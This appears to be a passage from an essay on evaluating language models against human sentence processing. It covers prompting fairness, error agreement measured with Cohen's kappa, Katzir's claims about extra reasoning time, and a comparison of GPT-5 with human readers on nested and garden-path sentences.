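Lampinen's main argument is that the right procedure also depends on the type of model. A narrow cognitive model, such as a small network trained only on correct sentences from a simple grammar, has learned one task, so a researcher can test it without explaining the task. A foundation model such as Chinchilla has learned to continue many kinds of text, so it needs to be shown which kind the experimenter wants. Lampinen compares testing it without context to shouting a question at a stranger on the street, who may well avoid the questioner instead of answering.

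Chinchilla chose the right verb in easy sentences without any examples. Lampinen's explanation for why missing context would hurt it only on hard sentences is that the evidence from the sentence combines with a fixed bias. Suppose, using invented odds, that the model has a general preference for plural verbs of 4 to 1. If the structure of an easy sentence favours the singular by 16 to 1, the combined odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the singular. If the structure of a harder sentence favours the singular by only 2 to 1, the same preference makes the plural twice as likely. Examples that strengthened the evidence for the singular to 8 to 1 would restore the correct choice without removing the bias. The model's error on the harder sentence would show that its grammatical evidence was weak, but not that it had none.

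Lampinen recommends giving a model examples whenever people get examples or practice. If experimenters improved the human instructions through pilot studies, a fair comparison may require putting the same effort into the model's prompt.

This defence can go too far, because a researcher can always claim that a failed model would have succeeded with a better prompt. Lampinen mentions that critics make the same complaint about human competence, which they consider impossible to disprove. A claim about prompting becomes testable once somebody specifies the prompt. Kanishka Misra and colleagues tested whether models can infer a thing's properties from its category. Adding examples improved the models' performance, but the gain depended on the model and on whether a simple shortcut led to the wrong answer. The original test conditions explained some of the earlier failures but not all.

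Critics can also overestimate people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. A critic makes this mistake by saying a language model behaves unlike people because it accepts a sentence with a missing verb, when many people accept such sentences too.

### Equal scores with different errors

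Even under fair conditions, people and a model with different abilities can get equal scores. In Lampinen's verb-choice data, people's error rate was 32.6% when they first encountered each violation after training, and Chinchilla's was 31.7% without examples. These rates are averages over the eight patterns of singular and plural nouns. But Chinchilla made no errors on one pattern where people missed 40% of the wrong verbs, and its error rate was more than twice theirs on another. The close averages may be a coincidence, but a researcher who saw only the averages would have no reason to suspect one.

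Researchers can measure the overlap in errors with Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here a person and a model agree on a sentence if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose each answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on about 49 questions (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong on about 9 (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree on about 58%. If they miss the same 30 questions, they agree on all 100 and kappa is 1. If each still gets 70 right but they miss entirely different questions, they agree on only 40, and kappa is (0.40 − 0.58) / 0.42, or −0.43.

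### Human errors as evidence

These differences matter most when a model is supposed to explain how people process sentences. Many procedures lead to the same correct answer, so correct answers are weak evidence of which one people use. Mistakes are more informative, because rival theories of memory predict difficulty at different words in a nested sentence. A theory of human sentence processing must therefore predict which sentences people get wrong and how.

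*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *human-level* from *human-like* systems. A human-level system matches or exceeds human accuracy. A human-like system resembles a human population in its errors, uncertainty and spread of answers, even if its accuracy is lower. In the paper's experiment, 117 people answered questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgement and social situations. On average, their answers matched the official labels only 69.7% of the time, so a model with a perfect score would often have answered differently from them.

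Matching human errors is not enough for a good theory. Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, argue that a scientific theory must give explanations that people can interpret, as well as predictions. They compare using language models to understand human language with using aeroplanes to understand how birds fly. The GPT-2 model that Yoshida and colleagues adjusted to fit reading times predicts much of the human slowdown without explaining it.

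The amount of training text also matters, because a model that needs centuries' worth of language to make human errors doesn't show how a person comes to make them after twenty years. Assuming a child hears about 30,000 words a day, Ziv and colleagues estimate that GPT-2's training text equals 730 years of human experience, and that a small Llama 3.2 model's equals over 800,000 years.

Ziv and colleagues allow for a more modest use of such models, which they call the Proxy View. A language model might be a poor theory of people but still stand in for a better theory that also lacks a built-in grammar. If a model learned a rule from a child-sized sample of text, that would suggest that a human learner might not need to be born with it. This argument depends on what the model can learn, so the model would not have to reproduce human errors. Ziv and colleagues found no support for this view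 in current models for the phenomena they examined.

Human errors are usually undesirable in a tool. A program for checking contracts, for example, should catch a missing verb even if a tired lawyer might overlook it. Ying and colleagues agree that copying human errors may be counterproductive in tasks with an objective standard, such as proving theorems. They also list uses for human-like systems, including simulated participants for pilot studies and assistants whose behaviour people can easily predict.

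A writing assistant that warns about garden-path sentences would also need to predict where people go wrong, but it wouldn't have to misread the sentences itself. A program could correctly explain "The horse raced past the barn fell" and still warn the writer that most readers will have trouble with it.

### Katzir's argument about extra time

Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, argues that even when a language model's errors look human, they have a different cause. People who misunderstand a nested sentence often succeed with more time, because their knowledge was adequate and the failure came from limited processing resources. A language model's behaviour, he argues, directly reflects its competence, so a failure always means that its knowledge is faulty, and more time will not help. If he is right, people and models can make the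 same mistake on the same sentence without having anything important in common.

Katzir illustrated this with GPT-3.5, because GPT-4 generally analysed nested sentences correctly. He asked GPT-3.5 what the mouse and the cat did in "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang". It replied that the sentence was nonsensical. When he told it to think a bit longer, it apologised and gave the same answer.

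That exchange is a poor test of whether extra time helps. A standard transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, and a request to think longer doesn't change that amount. The model could have done more computation by writing out the pairs of nouns and verbs before answering, but it gave its verdict without doing so.

Reasoning models provide a better test, and the results contradict Katzir's claim that there is no reason to expect more time to change how models handle centre-embedding. Claude did far better on easy questions about implausible nested sentences when it could write out its working, and GPT-5 did far better on garden-path sentences when Amouyal and colleagues raised its reasoning effort. Ziv and colleagues, who include Katzir, nevertheless repeated the claim in a January 2026 revision.

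Millière and Rathkopf used an experimental model that can take more time without writing anything, by updating its internal state repeatedly before it produces a word. The test sentence was about making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and the model had to decide what was too big for the jars. It preferred "jars" after a few updates and "glow sticks" after more. Its parameters, and so its stored knowledge, stayed the same throughout.

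A defender of Katzir could reply that written reasoning is a different activity from ordinary language processing. The model may be applying a method from linguistics textbooks, such as pairing the last noun with the first verb. Christiansen and Chater could say the same of people who work out nested sentences by bracketing them with a pencil. Anyone who counts those people's success as evidence of competence needs a reason not to count a model's success with written reasoning.

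Katzir's test remains useful because its results differ between models. Qwen-0.6B, for instance, got much worse at garden-path sentences with reasoning turned on. Faulty knowledge is a more plausible explanation for its errors than lack of time, though a very small model may also be bad at reasoning in writing. The results also don't show that models and people run short of the same resource. A model can do too little computation even with the whole sentence available, while a person may forget a noun despite having plenty of time.

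### Bias towards human ways of thinking

Millière and Rathkopf would describe Katzir's inference from failure to faulty knowledge as *auxiliary oversight*, which means overlooking other possible causes of a model's failure. They observe that psychologists argue from human performance to human competence in both directions, while researchers who study language models tend to argue only from failure to incompetence. They describe three kinds of cause that researchers may overlook:

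- *Auxiliary task demands* are extra things a test requires, such as reporting a grammaticality judgement in words when the researcher only wants to know whether the model distinguishes the two sentences.
- *Computational bottlenecks* are limits on how much processing the model can do before it answers.
- *Mechanistic interference* occurs when one process inside the model disrupts another that would have given the right answer.

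One example of interference comes from small transformers that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock. A network can develop a general method for these sums while memorised answers still interfere with it, and the network becomes more accurate on new sums once the memorised answers fade. A preference for plural verbs might similarly interfere with a language model's agreement mechanism, but researchers would have to find and separate the two processes to show that.

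Whether a task demand is auxiliary depends on the claim being tested. Having to answer in words is auxiliary if the claim is that a model distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but it is part of the ability being tested if the claim is that the model can advise a writer about grammar.

*Mechanistic chauvinism* is the assumption that a model lacks real competence because it solves a problem differently from people. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that adds numbers by a reliable, general method no person uses. It would be strange to say that this model can't add. They think some generative linguists make this mistake about syntax by defining competence as a particular system of rules that people are supposed to have. Under that definition, no test result could show that a model with a different mechanism is competent.

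This is a strong objection to denying that a model can process syntax, but it doesn't answer criticism of a model offered as a theory of how people do it. If people store a noun's number in a limited memory while a transformer looks it up in the earlier text, that difference is central for a psychologist, even though it doesn't matter to someone using the model. A high score is also not enough to show general competence. In a Pythia model, Yao and colleagues found an agreement circuit that still worked when a relative clause came between subject and verb. That is better evidence of a general method than success on one sentence pattern.

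Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to begin with human abilities, since people are the only undisputed example of language-driven thought. But they treat human competence as a guide to what to look for, not as a list of requirements. Researchers might start by looking for something like human working memory in a model, find that it keeps track of nouns differently, and revise their description of the ability. They also warn that a researcher can find a human-looking feature inside a large network that the network barely uses.

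### Scoring GPT-5 three ways

Two results from Amouyal and colleagues show why the choice of standard matters. The table compares GPT-5 at low reasoning effort with people.

| | Level 2 nesting | Garden paths (average of four types) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.0% | 46.8% |
| People | 32.3% | 25.8% |
| Rule standard | 2.0 points short of perfect | 53.2 points short of perfect |
| Human-accuracy standard | 65.7 points above people | 21.0 points above people |

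Under the rule standard, GPT-5 almost masters the nested sentences and fails more than half of the garden-path questions. An engineer who wants a program to extract facts from documents should use this standard, after removing questions with doubtful answer keys, because it reveals a weakness that comparison with people hides. It also shows that high reasoning effort helps, raising GPT-5's average on garden paths to 88.5%. This moves the model further from the human score, which doesn't matter for this purpose.

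GPT-5 meets the human-accuracy standard on both types of sentence if it only has to do at least as well as people. But people could not look back at the sentence, and in Goldberg and colleagues' experiment rereading raised scores by 12 points even on much simpler texts. A gain of that size would remove more than half of GPT-5's lead on garden-path sentences but less than a fifth of its lead on nested ones. The claim that GPT-5 is at least human-level is therefore much safer for nested sentences than for garden paths.

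Under the human error profile, the result depends on whether the researcher compares the order of difficulty or the size of the difference. People and GPT-5 both score lower on garden paths than on level 2 nesting, but the difference is 6.5 points for people and 51.2 for GPT-5. High reasoning effort reduces GPT-5's difference to 9.5 points, close to the human figure, but only because both of its scores are then near the top of the scale. A psychologist looking for a theory of human reading would reject GPT-5 at either setting, since it rarely fails on the nested sentences that most people get wrong.

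A developer could cite the 98% as evidence that GPT-5 handles nested clauses better than people do under those conditions, but it is also evidence that GPT-5 doesn't handle them the way people do.
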